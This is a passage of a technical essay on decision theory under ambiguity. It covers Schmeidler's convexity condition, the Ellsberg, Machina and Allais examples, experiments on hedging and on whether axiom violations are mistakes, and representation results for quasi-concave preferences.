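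The argument uses Choquet expected utility, the model that Schmeidler proposed. In place of a probability, the person gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. A larger event never gets a smaller weight, but the weights of separate events need not add up. With linear utility, a $100 bet on an event is worth 100 times the event's weight. In this model, Schmeidler's condition holds if and only if the weights v satisfy

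v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B.

Epstein tests the condition on another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or blue". In both cases they choose the known odds. Epstein offers two sets of weights:

| Event | Person 1 | Person 2 |
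|---|---|---|
| red | 8/24 | 2/24 |
| blue | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| green | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| blue or green | 13/24 | 8/24 |
| red or blue | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| red or green | 12/24 | 12/24 |

Person 1 makes the typical choices but violates the condition, because the weights of blue and green add up to 14/24, more than the 13/24 weight of "blue or green". As a result, Person 1 values bets on blue and on green at about $29.17 each, but values their even mixture, which pays $50 on either colour, at about $27.08. Person 2 satisfies the condition but makes the opposite choices, preferring blue to red and "red or blue" to "blue or green". So a preference for known odds neither implies convexity nor follows from it.

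Person 2 is also odd in giving red a weight of only 1/12, when 1/3 of the balls are red. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, show more generally that a liking for hedges does not ensure Ellsberg's choices if the person departs from expected utility when the odds are known. If someone instead takes the known odds at face value, red has a weight of 1/3 and "blue or green" has 2/3. If they also treat blue and green alike, the condition limits the weight of blue to at most 1/3 and that of "red or blue" to at most 2/3, so they cannot prefer the unknown odds.

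This restores the connection in only one direction, because Ellsberg's choices still don't imply the condition. A person who takes the known odds at face value could give blue and green weights of 0.3 each, and "red or blue" and "red or green" weights of 0.5 each. They would make Ellsberg's choices but violate the condition, because the weights on red and blue add up to 1/3 + 0.3, which is more than 0.5.

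Epstein takes another example from Jiankang Zhang, in which an urn holds 100 balls, each red, blue, green or white. Red and blue balls together number 50, as do green and blue. A cautious person might weight each event by the largest known probability of any event it contains. "Red or blue" and "green or blue" then each have a weight of 1/2. Their union also has a weight of 1/2, and blue alone has a weight of 0. The condition fails because 1/2 + 0 is less than 1/2 + 1/2.

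I would not count this example against convexity. An even mixture of the two $100 bets pays $100 on blue, $50 on red or green, and nothing on white. Its expected payoff is $50 whatever the composition of the urn, but the Choquet formula gives it a value of $25. Someone who valued acts by their lowest expected payoff over all possible compositions would give each individual bet the same value as the cautious person does, but would value the mixture at $50 and satisfy convexity.

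Theorists who go on using Schmeidler's condition have an answer to the complaint about missing lotteries. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, in *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, define mixtures that average utilities instead of odds, and they recover the necessary utilities from preferences over acts alone. Dean and Ortoleva adapt the method to coin tosses, where it is easier to follow. To find the amount z halfway between x and y, look for a z that makes the person indifferent between two gambles:

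1. an even chance of x or y;
2. an even chance of two sure amounts, one as good as an even chance of x or z, the other as good as an even chance of z or y.

For an expected-utility maximizer, this happens exactly when the utility of z is the average of the utilities of x and y. If u(x) = √x, the amount halfway between 0 and 100 is 25, so the even mixture of the two colour bets is (25, 25). An SEU maximizer who thinks the colours equally likely is indifferent between this mixture and each bet, while someone who dislikes ambiguity prefers the mixture. Averaging utilities thus removes the effect of risk without using lotteries. Person 1 is still a problem for the condition, because their utility is linear and the new mixtures are therefore the same as averages of money.

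Under Epstein's own definition, one person is more uncertainty averse than another if, whenever the second prefers an unambiguous act to some other act, the first does too. A person is uncertainty averse if they are more so than someone who assigns a probability to every event. Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci proposed a similar definition in 2002, with an SEU maximizer as the benchmark and sure payoffs as the unambiguous acts. By their test, both Person 1 and Person 2 are ambiguity averse, because assigning each colour a probability of one third gives every event at least as much weight as either person does. This result is awkward because Person 2 bets on the unknown odds. None of these definitions has won general agreement.

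Epstein accepts that convexity may be a useful assumption about money acts, and objects only to interpreting it as a dislike of ambiguity for such acts. Rigotti and colleagues assume convexity to study trade, and they need only that people prefer to smooth payoffs across states, for whatever reason.

### Unlikely gains and losses

Ellsberg also gave an example in which ambiguity can be attractive. One urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours, and another holds 100 balls of those colours in unknown proportions. He expected most people to prefer the known urn for a bet that wins on nine colours and loses on one. But for a bet that wins on only one colour, he thought a significant number would prefer the unknown urn, where the chance of winning might be much higher than 10%.

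Such a preference violates Schmeidler's condition if the person likes betting on all ten colours equally. Mixing the ten bets on the unknown urn in equal proportions gives a 10% chance of winning whichever colour comes up, which is as good as a bet on the known urn. If preferences are complete and transitive, the condition requires this mixture to be at least as good as each separate bet, but the person likes it less.

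Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, ran an experiment with more than 500 participants. Each participant chose a colour and then compared a bag of 100 chips in unknown proportions with a bag whose proportions they could see. The bags held at most two colours or at most ten. Depending on the group, a participant could win €20, lose €20, or either win or lose €10. Participants showed the usual ambiguity aversion for gains with two colours, but with losses or with ten colours they were neutral or preferred the unknown bag.

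Fair Observer's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* reports a similar pattern with investments. In a study by Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg, Mitchell and Peijnenburg, people tended to avoid ambiguity for likely gains but sought it for unlikely gains and for losses.

These findings are direct evidence against Schmeidler's condition. Whether they also count against convexity over money depends on how people feel about risk. The average of ten $100 bets, one on each colour, is a sure $10. Anyone who values the ten bets equally and prefers a single bet to the $10 violates convexity over money, but this may be because they like long shots, even when the odds are known. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi cite evidence that investors sometimes seek risk, and that contracts can give fund managers a reason to do so.

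Another challenge comes from an example Mark Machina published in 2009. It has four states. The first two together have a probability of one half, as do the last two, but nobody knows how the probability divides within each pair.

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| B | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
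| D | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Reversing the order of A's payoffs gives D, and reversing B's gives C. Machina thought it plausible to prefer B to A and C to D, since B and C each pay a sure $4,000 in one pair of states. Olivier L'Haridon and Lætitia Placido found these preferences in an experiment in 2010. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi report a later proof that these preferences, though they look cautious, violate Schmeidler's condition for anyone who treats the symmetric states alike and maximizes expected utility when there is no ambiguity.

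### Do people want the coin?

If people who dislike ambiguity value hedges, they should like having a coin flip decide which colour they bet on. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, tested this with 90 participants at the University of Mannheim. Each participant valued tickets that paid 100 units of experimental money if a ball from a given urn was yellow, or if it was white. They also valued a "chameleon" ticket, which became a yellow ticket on the urn with an unknown mix of colours if a coin landed heads, and a white ticket on the same urn if it landed tails.

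Of the participants who valued yellow and white equally on the unknown urn, 35 were averse to uncertainty. Only 6 of them valued the chameleon ticket above the plain tickets, while 17 valued it the same and 12 valued it less. Dominiak and Schnedler could not reject the hypothesis that attitudes to uncertainty and to the chameleon ticket were unrelated.

The predicted choices of ambiguity-averse people depend on how the coin is modelled. If the coin is part of the lottery that an act pays in each state, as in Schmeidler's setting, they should like the chameleon ticket. If heads and tails are part of the state, giving four states, the Choquet model with Schmeidler's condition on the weights predicts indifference. Of the 29 uncertainty-averse participants who also thought the coin fair, 16 were indifferent, four liked the chameleon ticket and nine disliked it. Neither way of modelling the coin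 explains the dislike. Those nine may have disliked the added complexity, or giving up control over the colour.

None of these tickets averages payoffs, so the results do not test convexity over money. Testing that would mean checking whether people who are indifferent between the two colours prefer a plain ticket to a sure 50 units.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found more evidence that people use a random device as a hedge. Experimenters often ask for several choices and then pay for one at random. Suppose a person chooses the unknown bag both for a bet on red and for a bet on blue. Whichever colour comes up, they have an even chance of being paid for the bet that won, just as they would with Raiffa's coin.

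In the main experiment, a known bag held one red chip and one blue chip, and an unknown bag held two chips that could each be either colour. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so people who chose the known bag gave up money to avoid ambiguity. When participants made only one choice, about 50% took the known bag. When they made several choices and a random draw decided which one counted, only 25% to 29% consistently took it. The timing of this draw, before or after the chips, made no clear difference.

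Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as a single problem and hedged. The comparison between groups may overstate this share. In the groups with several choices, a person had to choose the known bag twice to count as ambiguity averse, but only once in the group with a single choice, so a careless answer was more likely to remove someone from the count in the groups with several choices. In a follow-up, the researchers filled the unknown bag only after participants had made their single choice, so tossing an imaginary coin could no longer help them hedge. Behaviour did not change, which suggests that few people hedge in their heads when they aren't given a random device.

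The two experiments are hard to reconcile if each person has one settled attitude to randomizing. Some people may use a hedge without recognizing its value when asked to price it. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang 2024) reports experiments in which behaviour reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem. If such misunderstanding is common, choices about coin flips are weak evidence for or against a considered preference for hedging.

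### Sharing risk without convexity

Economists often use convexity to explain why people insure one another. Suppose two farmers' harvests total 40 in each of two states, but one farmer has (14, 26) and the other has (26, 14). If both dislike risk and agree on the probabilities, they can gain by pooling their harvests. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi show that this conclusion holds under conditions much weaker than convexity.

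Strict pseudoconcavity at certainty concerns only comparisons with a sure payoff. If the indifference curve through the sure payoff (x, x) is smooth at that point, the rest of the curve must lie strictly above its tangent line there. The slope of the tangent gives a probability for each state, so the person must strictly prefer x for sure to any other act whose expected payoff under those probabilities is x. The condition places no such limit on how the curve bends between two uncertain acts.

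A simplified version of one of their examples uses money in place of utility. There are two equally likely states, and the value of an act is its average payoff minus 1.5 × ln(1 + h²/3), where h is half the gap between its two payoffs.

| Act | Average | h | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (17, 23) | 20 | 3 | 17.92 |
| (14, 32) | 23 | 9 | 18.00 |
| (15.5, 27.5) | 21.5 | 6 | 17.65 |

The last act is the even mixture of the other two and is worse than both, so the preference is not convex. The penalty rises quickly at first and then flattens, so a person who already bears a lot of risk is fairly tolerant of more. The preference is still strongly monotone, and a sure payoff is always better than an uncertain act with the same average.

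If both farmers have preferences of this kind, every efficient division of the 40 (one where neither farmer can be made better off without hurting the other) insures both of them fully. If a division leaves their payoffs uncertain, each farmer could instead get the average of their own payoffs for sure. These averages add up to 40, so the new division is feasible, and it makes both farmers better off.

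Every full-insurance division is also efficient. A farmer is at least as well off with an uncertain act as with a sure x only if the act's average is above x. The total is fixed at 40, so the two farmers' averages cannot both rise, and any move to uncertain payoffs hurts at least one of them.

The farmers must agree on probabilities, since people with different beliefs may prefer to bet. The total harvest must also be constant, since somebody has to bear the loss if the whole harvest can fail. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi leave the case of a varying total without convexity to future research.

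## Why independence is not among the conditions

Expected utility requires independence, which is a stronger condition on mixtures than convexity. Under independence, a is at least as good as b if and only if λa + (1 − λ)c is at least as good as λb + (1 − λ)c, for every third option c and every weight λ above 0. Setting c equal to b gives convexity, which requires that if a is at least as good as b, then λa + (1 − λ)b is also at least as good as b.

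Machina and Siniscalchi explain independence with a coin. If the coin lands tails, the person gets c whatever they choose. Their choice matters only if it lands heads, when they get a or b, so they should choose as they would between a and b.

Independence is unreasonable for mixtures that average money. Suppose a person finds (100, 0) and (0, 100) equally good. Averaging each with (0, 100) gives (50, 50) and (0, 100). Independence would then require the person to find a sure 50 no better than the gamble, which rules out disliking risk. Theorists therefore apply independence to lotteries, where mixing averages probabilities, or to payoffs measured in utility.

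### Straight and parallel curves

Suppose a person is indifferent between the acts f = (8, 2) and g = (2, 6), where each pair lists an act's utilities in two states. Mixing f with g gives a point on the line segment between them, and mixing g with itself gives g. Independence implies that these two results are equally good, so every point on the segment is as good as g, and the indifference curve between f and g is straight.

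Mixing each of f and g equally with (10, 10) gives (9, 6) and (6, 8), which must also be equally good. The line between them is half as long as the line from f to g and has the same slope. Mixing with other acts produces parallel lines elsewhere on the plane. Because these lines all have the same slope, giving up 6 in the first state for 4 in the second always leaves this person equally well off, so they act as if the first state had a probability of 0.4.

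The four conditions allow indifference curves to bend and their slopes to vary. For example, the maxmin person who values the even mixture of the two colour bets above either bet violates independence. Bewley's model keeps independence but drops completeness.

Savage's acts contain no lotteries, so his second postulate, the sure-thing principle, is about states. If two acts have the same payoffs outside some event, changing those shared payoffs must not change how the acts are ranked. With two states and money payoffs, strict monotonicity already ensures this, because the act that pays more in the remaining state is better whatever the shared payoff is.

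The principle is much stronger with three or more states. If preferences are also complete, transitive, continuous and strictly monotone, a theorem of Debreu's implies that the value of an act is a sum such as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃). If we measure the payoff in each state i by vᵢ, the indifference surfaces are again flat and parallel. Writing each vᵢ as a probability times a common utility requires further assumptions.

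### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais put a pair of choices to Savage in 1952. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) repeats the legend that Allais interrupted a talk to do so. In the usual version, the person draws one of 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
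| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Under expected utility, with payoffs in millions, the first choice means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

or 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). The second choice gives the same inequality reversed. The table shows why: C and D differ from A and B only in the payoff on tickets 12 to 100, which is the same for both options in each pair.

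Savage also chose A and D at first. After working through the tickets, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

The four conditions do not require that correction. Suppose a person values an act at 0.8 times its expected utility plus 0.2 times its lowest utility, with u(x) = √x. Then A is worth 1, B about 0.89, C about 0.09 and D about 0.18, so the person chooses A over B and D over C. Their preferences are complete and transitive because each act has a numerical value, and strongly monotone because paying more in every state raises both the expected utility and the lowest utility. They are convex because both of these are concave in the payoffs.

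Someone can even make Allais's choices while respecting the sure-thing principle. Take the regret rule from the discussion of transitivity, which squares differences in utility, and let the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. Tickets on which two options pay the same add nothing to the comparison. A therefore beats B by 0.01 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.006, and C beats D by the same amount. But if C and D depend on separate draws, the comparison changes:

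- C alone pays out with probability 0.099, which adds 0.099 in its favour.
- D alone pays out with probability 0.089, which counts 0.089 × 1.44 ≈ 0.128 against C.
- Both pay out with probability 0.011, which counts about 0.0004 against C.

The person now prefers D, although the odds of each prize are unchanged. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the dispute between Allais and Savage on transitivity and on the principle that only the odds of the outcomes matter.

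### An argument from dominance

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys it without knowing who will win. The argument for strong monotonicity is similar, in that nothing a person could learn about the state would make them switch acts.

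Baccelli and Hartmann show that, for complete and transitive preferences, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to a dominance condition on events. With two events, E and not-E, suppose f's payoffs on E are at least as good as g's when both acts' payoffs on not-E are replaced with those of some act h. Suppose also that f's payoffs on not-E are at least as good as g's when both acts' payoffs on E are replaced with h's. The condition then requires f to be at least as good as g.

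The sure-thing principle implies this when preferences are transitive. In the first comparison, replacing h with f on not-E shows that f is at least as good as the act that pays g on E and f on not-E. In the second comparison, replacing h with g on E shows that this combined act is at least as good as g. By transitivity, f is at least as good as g.

The weak point is the replacement of h. Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green shows what can go wrong. The last column gives the lowest expected payoff of each bet if anywhere from none to all of the 60 may be blue:

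| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| Blue | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Red or green | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 |
| Blue or green | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

A maxmin person prefers betting on red to betting on blue, but prefers "blue or green" to "red or green". Their choice between red and blue depends on what green pays, because someone who wins on both blue and green has a known two-in-three chance of winning. They therefore have no single preference between red and blue "given that the ball is not green". Strong monotonicity avoids this difficulty because it ranks one act above another only when the first pays more in every state.

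### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Raiffa gave a more direct argument against these choices. Someone who prefers red to blue, and "blue or green" to "red or green", should prefer tossing a coin between the two bets they like to tossing a coin between the two they dislike. But with either toss, a ball of any colour wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both tosses therefore give an even chance of $100, which leaves no reason to prefer one of them.

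An ambiguity-averse person may not accept Raiffa's first step, from preferences between bets to preferences between coin tosses. The coin removes the ambiguity of the two disliked bets, so the person can prefer both of the other bets and still be indifferent between the tosses. Raiffa's step is itself a form of independence, so the argument gives someone who does not already find independence attractive little reason to adopt it.

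Raiffa also assumes that a person cares only about the overall odds, not the stages that produce them. Machina and Siniscalchi report that Yoram Halevy tested this in 2007 by adding two urns whose contents depended on known odds. People who treated two-stage gambles as equivalent to their overall odds were typically also neutral toward ambiguity.

Raiffa's other argument, about tossing a coin to pick the colour, does not depend on the first step. Someone who takes a known 49% chance over a bet on either colour from the unknown urn could have had a 50% chance by tossing the coin. This argument is hard to answer if they can commit to betting on the colour the coin picks. But once the coin has landed, they may prefer the 49% bet again.

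### Plans that people abandon

The most general argument for independence concerns such changes of mind. In the example with 100 tickets, suppose the person first learns only whether their ticket is numbered 12 or higher. If it is, they receive a fixed amount x. Otherwise they choose between a sure $1 million and keeping the ticket, which pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1.

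If x is $1 million, planning to take the sure million gives A and planning to keep the ticket gives B. If x is zero, the same plans give C and D. Someone with Allais's preferences therefore plans to take the million in the first case and to keep the ticket in the second. But once they reach the choice, the two cases offer the same possibilities. If they consider only what can still happen, they make the same choice in both cases and so abandon one of the plans.

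The person who puts a weight of 0.2 on the lowest utility gives up the first. They apply the same formula to the eleven remaining tickets and value the ticket at about 1.63 and the sure million at 1, so they keep the ticket.

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Peter Hammond developed this line of argument for decision trees in general. To derive independence, suppose a person will choose between lotteries p and q with probability λ, and will otherwise receive r. Three assumptions suffice:

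1. They judge a plan by the overall odds of its outcomes.
2. They carry out the plan they judged best, which is called dynamic consistency.
3. When the choice arrives, they ignore branches of the tree that can no longer occur.

By the third assumption, they choose between p and q as if r had never been possible. By the second, their plan must match that choice. By the first, they must then rank λp + (1 − λ)r and λq + (1 − λ)r in the same order as p and q.

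Machina and Siniscalchi describe a similar problem with Ellsberg's urn. The person can stop and take a known 50% chance of $100, or continue and learn whether the ball is green. A green ball pays $100. If it isn't green, they choose whether to bet on red or on blue.

At the outset, the maxmin person's best plan is to continue and then bet on blue. This plan wins on blue or green, which has a known chance of two in three, so it is worth $67, while stopping is worth $50. Suppose they then learn that the ball is not green and update every prior. The chance of red now ranges from one third to 1, and the chance of blue from 0 to two thirds. A bet on red is now worth $33 and a bet on blue is worth nothing, so they switch to red.

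If they foresee the switch, continuing is worth only $33 to them at the outset, because the lowest chance of winning on red or green is one third. They therefore stop, and accept a 50% chance of winning when they could have had 67%.

### Must a person ignore what did not happen?

Mark Machina replied to such arguments in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) by rejecting the third assumption. In one of his examples, a mother has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. The mother refuses because he has had his chance. She is carrying out her plan, which makes sense only given that Benjamin could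 have won the first toss.

Machina and Siniscalchi describe how Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff adapted this idea to ambiguity. In the urn problem, a person can bet on blue if a green ball would have paid $100 and on red if it would have paid nothing, and so carry out the best plan in each case. The drawback is that two people with the same beliefs, tastes and remaining options may properly choose differently because of prizes neither can now receive. Someone who applies the rule consistently must also keep track of risks long past.

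In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept the second and third assumptions, but only for one given tree. If a coin toss decides which bets on the urn a person will be offered, the maxmin person can make Ellsberg's choices without changing plans. In the urn problem, the person changes plans because learning that the ball is not green splits "blue or green", an event with known odds. Requiring consistency in every possible tree would bring back the sure-thing principle, but a person faces only some of those trees.

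Jerry Green asked in 1987 what protects a person from "making book against oneself", or accepting a series of trades that ends in a worse distribution of outcomes than they started with. His answer was a condition weaker than independence, that a mixture of two lotteries is never preferred to the better of the two. The mother violates this condition. If she ignored the past, she would pay a small fee for a second toss after the first and end up with the same even odds, less the fee. Someone who dislikes tosses has no reason to buy another. A risk-averse expected-utility maximizer satisfies both Green's condition and convexity over money.

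Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein renewed this criticism in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009). In the urn problem, the person would be better off not learning whether the ball is green. Without that information, they could bet on "blue or green" and keep their $67, so they would pay up to $17 to avoid learning it for free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein found such implications so unreasonable that they doubted whether Ellsberg's choices express rational preferences. They suggested that people misapply a rule of thumb that works well when the person offering a bet may know more than they do.

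Marciano Siniscalchi replied the same year, in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, that the person does value information. If they could commit to a plan, the information couldn't hurt them, because the plan could ignore it. They refuse the information to stop themselves from switching to red, much as someone on a diet keeps cake out of the house. This explains the refusal, but it doesn't show that a rational person should have preferences that require such precautions.

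Both sides accept the derivation. They disagree about whether a rational person may let a present choice depend on events that could have happened but did not, or may foresee a change of mind and plan around it. Anyone who thinks a rational person may do neither has to accept independence, if they also judge plans by their outcomes and want to be consistent in every decision tree.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, denies that such consistency matters. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good result from the crops available, so how they would choose from other menus is irrelevant. Manski concludes that any rule that respects dominance is rational and that expected utility has no special status. But by the same reasoning, he sees a clear basis for transitivity only where dominance ranks the actions. Someone who wants to give up independence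 and keep all four conditions therefore needs a different argument.

### Do people regard violations as mistakes?

Savage treated his own first answer to Allais as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people see such choices the same way. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, simple rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. They also saw the opposite of each rule, to check whether they would accept any rule they were shown. Later they chose between actual lotteries, and the researchers showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

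The first three columns are percentages of participants, and the third includes only those who had accepted the rule. The last three are percentages of conflicts.

| Rule | Accepted rule | Accepted opposite | Broke rule at least once | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 90 | 9 | 85 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Consistency (same choice each time) | 85 | 5 | 46 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
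| Transitivity | 83 | 11 | 43 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Best of three is also best of two | 83 | 12 | 38 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Independence | 83 | 14 | 75 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence (a shared part does not matter) | 82 | 15 | 24 | 55 | 0 | 41 |

In the remaining conflicts, participants changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Violation rates can't be compared across rules, because the researchers picked lotteries that had produced violations before and used more of them for some rules than for others.

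Across all six rules, participants changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is weaker for independence. Participants left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often.

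Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. Participants revised their choices toward the rule more often than toward its opposite only for transitivity and the rule about the best of three. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the best-of-three rule. Some of the other comparisons are based on very few cases, such as seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency, but the online result for independence is based on several hundred.

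In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They also used lotteries for which a person might break a rule to avoid regret. In the main experiment, with 237 participants, 83% accepted stochastic dominance and 68% transitivity, but only 40% accepted branch independence. They counted a violation as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity as well as for branch independence, so these results do not single out independence as the condition to drop.

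Most people don't come to agree on the sure-thing principle after reading the arguments. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that violations of the principle persisted after people had read a case for it. A later version of the study gave each of 147 paid participants the argument against the choice they had just made. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to violating it after reading Allais's. The share of violators was about 40% both before and after.

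## What the four conditions imply together

Someone who satisfies the four conditions but not independence may have no single prior and utility of money that explain their choices. If their ranking is also continuous, there is still a function V on acts such that a ≽ b exactly when V(a) ≥ V(b). V rises when every payoff rises, and it is quasi-concave, meaning that its value at a mixture of two acts is at least the smaller of its values at those acts.

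### Building the utility function

We can build V by assigning each act the sure payoff that the person considers exactly as good. For example, by strong monotonicity, the act (2, 10) is better than any sure payoff below 2 and worse than any above 10. By completeness, every sure payoff is at least as good as the act, no better than it, or both. Under continuity, each of these two groups of sure payoffs is a closed set. Two non-empty closed sets that together cover the whole line of sure payoffs must share a point, and that point is a sure payoff exactly as good as (2, 10). There is only one such payoff, because a higher sure payoff strictly dominates a lower one. V(2, 10) is that payoff, and we define V for every other act in the same way.

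Ranking acts then amounts to ranking sure payoffs. By transitivity, a ≽ b exactly when a sure V(a) is at least as good as a sure V(b), and by strong monotonicity this means V(a) ≥ V(b). If a ≫ b, then V(a) > V(b). V is quasi-concave because, under convexity, a mixture of two acts is at least as good as the worse of them. Conversely, any ranking of acts by a continuous, quasi-concave function that rises whenever every payoff rises satisfies continuity and all four conditions.

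Without continuity, the four conditions do not guarantee a utility function of any kind. Recall the person with regular preferences who ranks acts by the first payoff and breaks ties in favour of a higher second payoff. To them, (1, 5) is better than a sure 1 and worse than every sure payoff above 1, so no sure payoff is exactly as good. Nor would any other way of choosing V work:

1. For every number x, (x, 1) is better than (x, 0). So V(x, 1) > V(x, 0), and some fraction lies between these two values.
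2. If y is greater than x, then (y, 0) is better than (x, 1). The fraction for y is therefore greater than the fraction for x.
3. Every real number x thus has its own fraction. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

Continuity fails here because (1 + 1/n, 0) is better than (1, 1) for every n, while (1, 0) is worse. No finite record of choices could reveal this failure, because for any finite list of acts, someone who ranked them by x + εy, with ε small enough, would make the same choices. Continuity is therefore a mild assumption about behaviour, even though the representation depends on it.

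### Quasi-concave but not concave

Any strictly increasing transformation of V represents the same preference. For example, √(xy) and xy rank acts with positive payoffs x and y the same way, but only √(xy) is concave, which means that its value at a mixture of two acts is never below the weighted average of its values at those acts. The function xy equals 1 at (1, 1) and 9 at (3, 3), which average to 5, but it equals only 4 at the midpoint (2, 2). Both functions are quasi-concave, because quasi-concavity depends only on how the acts are ranked.

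Monteiro, in *A class of convex preferences without concave representation*, credits Bruno de Finetti with first studying, in 1949, whether every quasi-concave utility function has a concave relabelling. Some do not. Schummer (1998), in *A Pedagogical Example of Non-concavifiable Preferences*, describes preferences whose indifference curves are straight lines that would all meet at one point if extended. With the payoffs multiplied by ten, that point is (0, 20), and no act pays more than 10 in the second state. The index x/(20 − y) then ranks the acts, where x and y are the payoffs in the first and second states. The acts (4, 10), (6, 5) and (8, 0) all have an index of 0.4, and (6, 5) is the even mixture of the other two.

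Taking 1 cent from the first payoff of (4, 10) and 3 cents from the first payoff of (8, 0) lowers the first payoff of their even mixture by 2 cents.

| Act | Cut in first payoff | Fall in index |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 10) | 0.01 | 0.00100 |
| (6, 5) | 0.02 | 0.00133 |
| (8, 0) | 0.03 | 0.00150 |

The index of the mixture falls by 0.00133, more than the average fall of 0.00125 for the other two acts. A relabelling changes how much utility corresponds to a given change in the index, but this ratio is nearly constant over a small enough range. The mixture therefore also loses more utility than the other two acts do on average. All three started with equal utility, so the mixture now has less utility than the average of the other two, and the relabelled function is not concave.

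(This assumes that the relabelling has a positive slope at 0.4. If the new function were concave, the relabelling would have a positive slope at almost every level of the index, and the same comparison works at each of them.)

Monteiro proves that when payoffs cannot be negative, a person who always prefers more money in any state and whose indifference curves are straight has a concave utility function only if those curves are all parallel. In that case, the person ranks acts by expected payoff under a single prior. Reny's *A simple proof of the nonconcavifiability of functions with linear not-all-parallel contour* (2013) gives a short proof of a more general version, inspired by an intuitive argument by Robert Aumann.

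Curved indifference curves can have the same problem. In Schummer's main example, preferences are smooth and every mixture of two equally good acts is strictly better than both. Among acts whose payoffs add up to 4, the person likes (2, 2) best. For every s between 0 and 1, they are indifferent between (1 + s², 3 − s²) and (3 − s, 1 + s), so (1.25, 2.75) is as good as (2.5, 1.5). Suppose this person had a concave utility function. It would rise at a finite rate from (1, 3) towards (2, 2), so moving a small distance s² would bring a gain roughly proportional to s². Moving a distance s from (3, 1) towards (2, 2) brings the same gain, which is tiny compared with s, so the function would have zero slope at (3, 1) in that direction. A concave function that starts with zero slope cannot rise later in the same direction, so it could not rank (2, 2) above (3, 1), as this person does.

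Whitmeyer calls preferences "strongly convex" if they have a continuous, increasing and concave utility function. A risk-averse person with maxmin preferences has such a function, because the minimum of several concave functions is concave.

### The lowest value over all priors

The function V does not mention probabilities. The theorem that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved in 2011 brings them back by expressing V as

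V(a) = min over p of G(E_p u(a), p).

Here E_p u(a) is the expected utility of a under the prior p, and the minimum is over all priors. The theorem is set in the Anscombe–Aumann framework and assumes continuity and expected utility for lotteries with known odds, which yields u. Cerreia-Vioglio's restatement also requires arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad consequences.

Apart from technical continuity requirements, G has three properties. It never falls when the expected utility t rises. It is quasi-convex, so its value at an average of two pairs (t, p) is at most the larger of its values at those pairs. For each t, the lowest value of G(t, p) over all priors p is t. Once u is fixed, only one G fits the preference.

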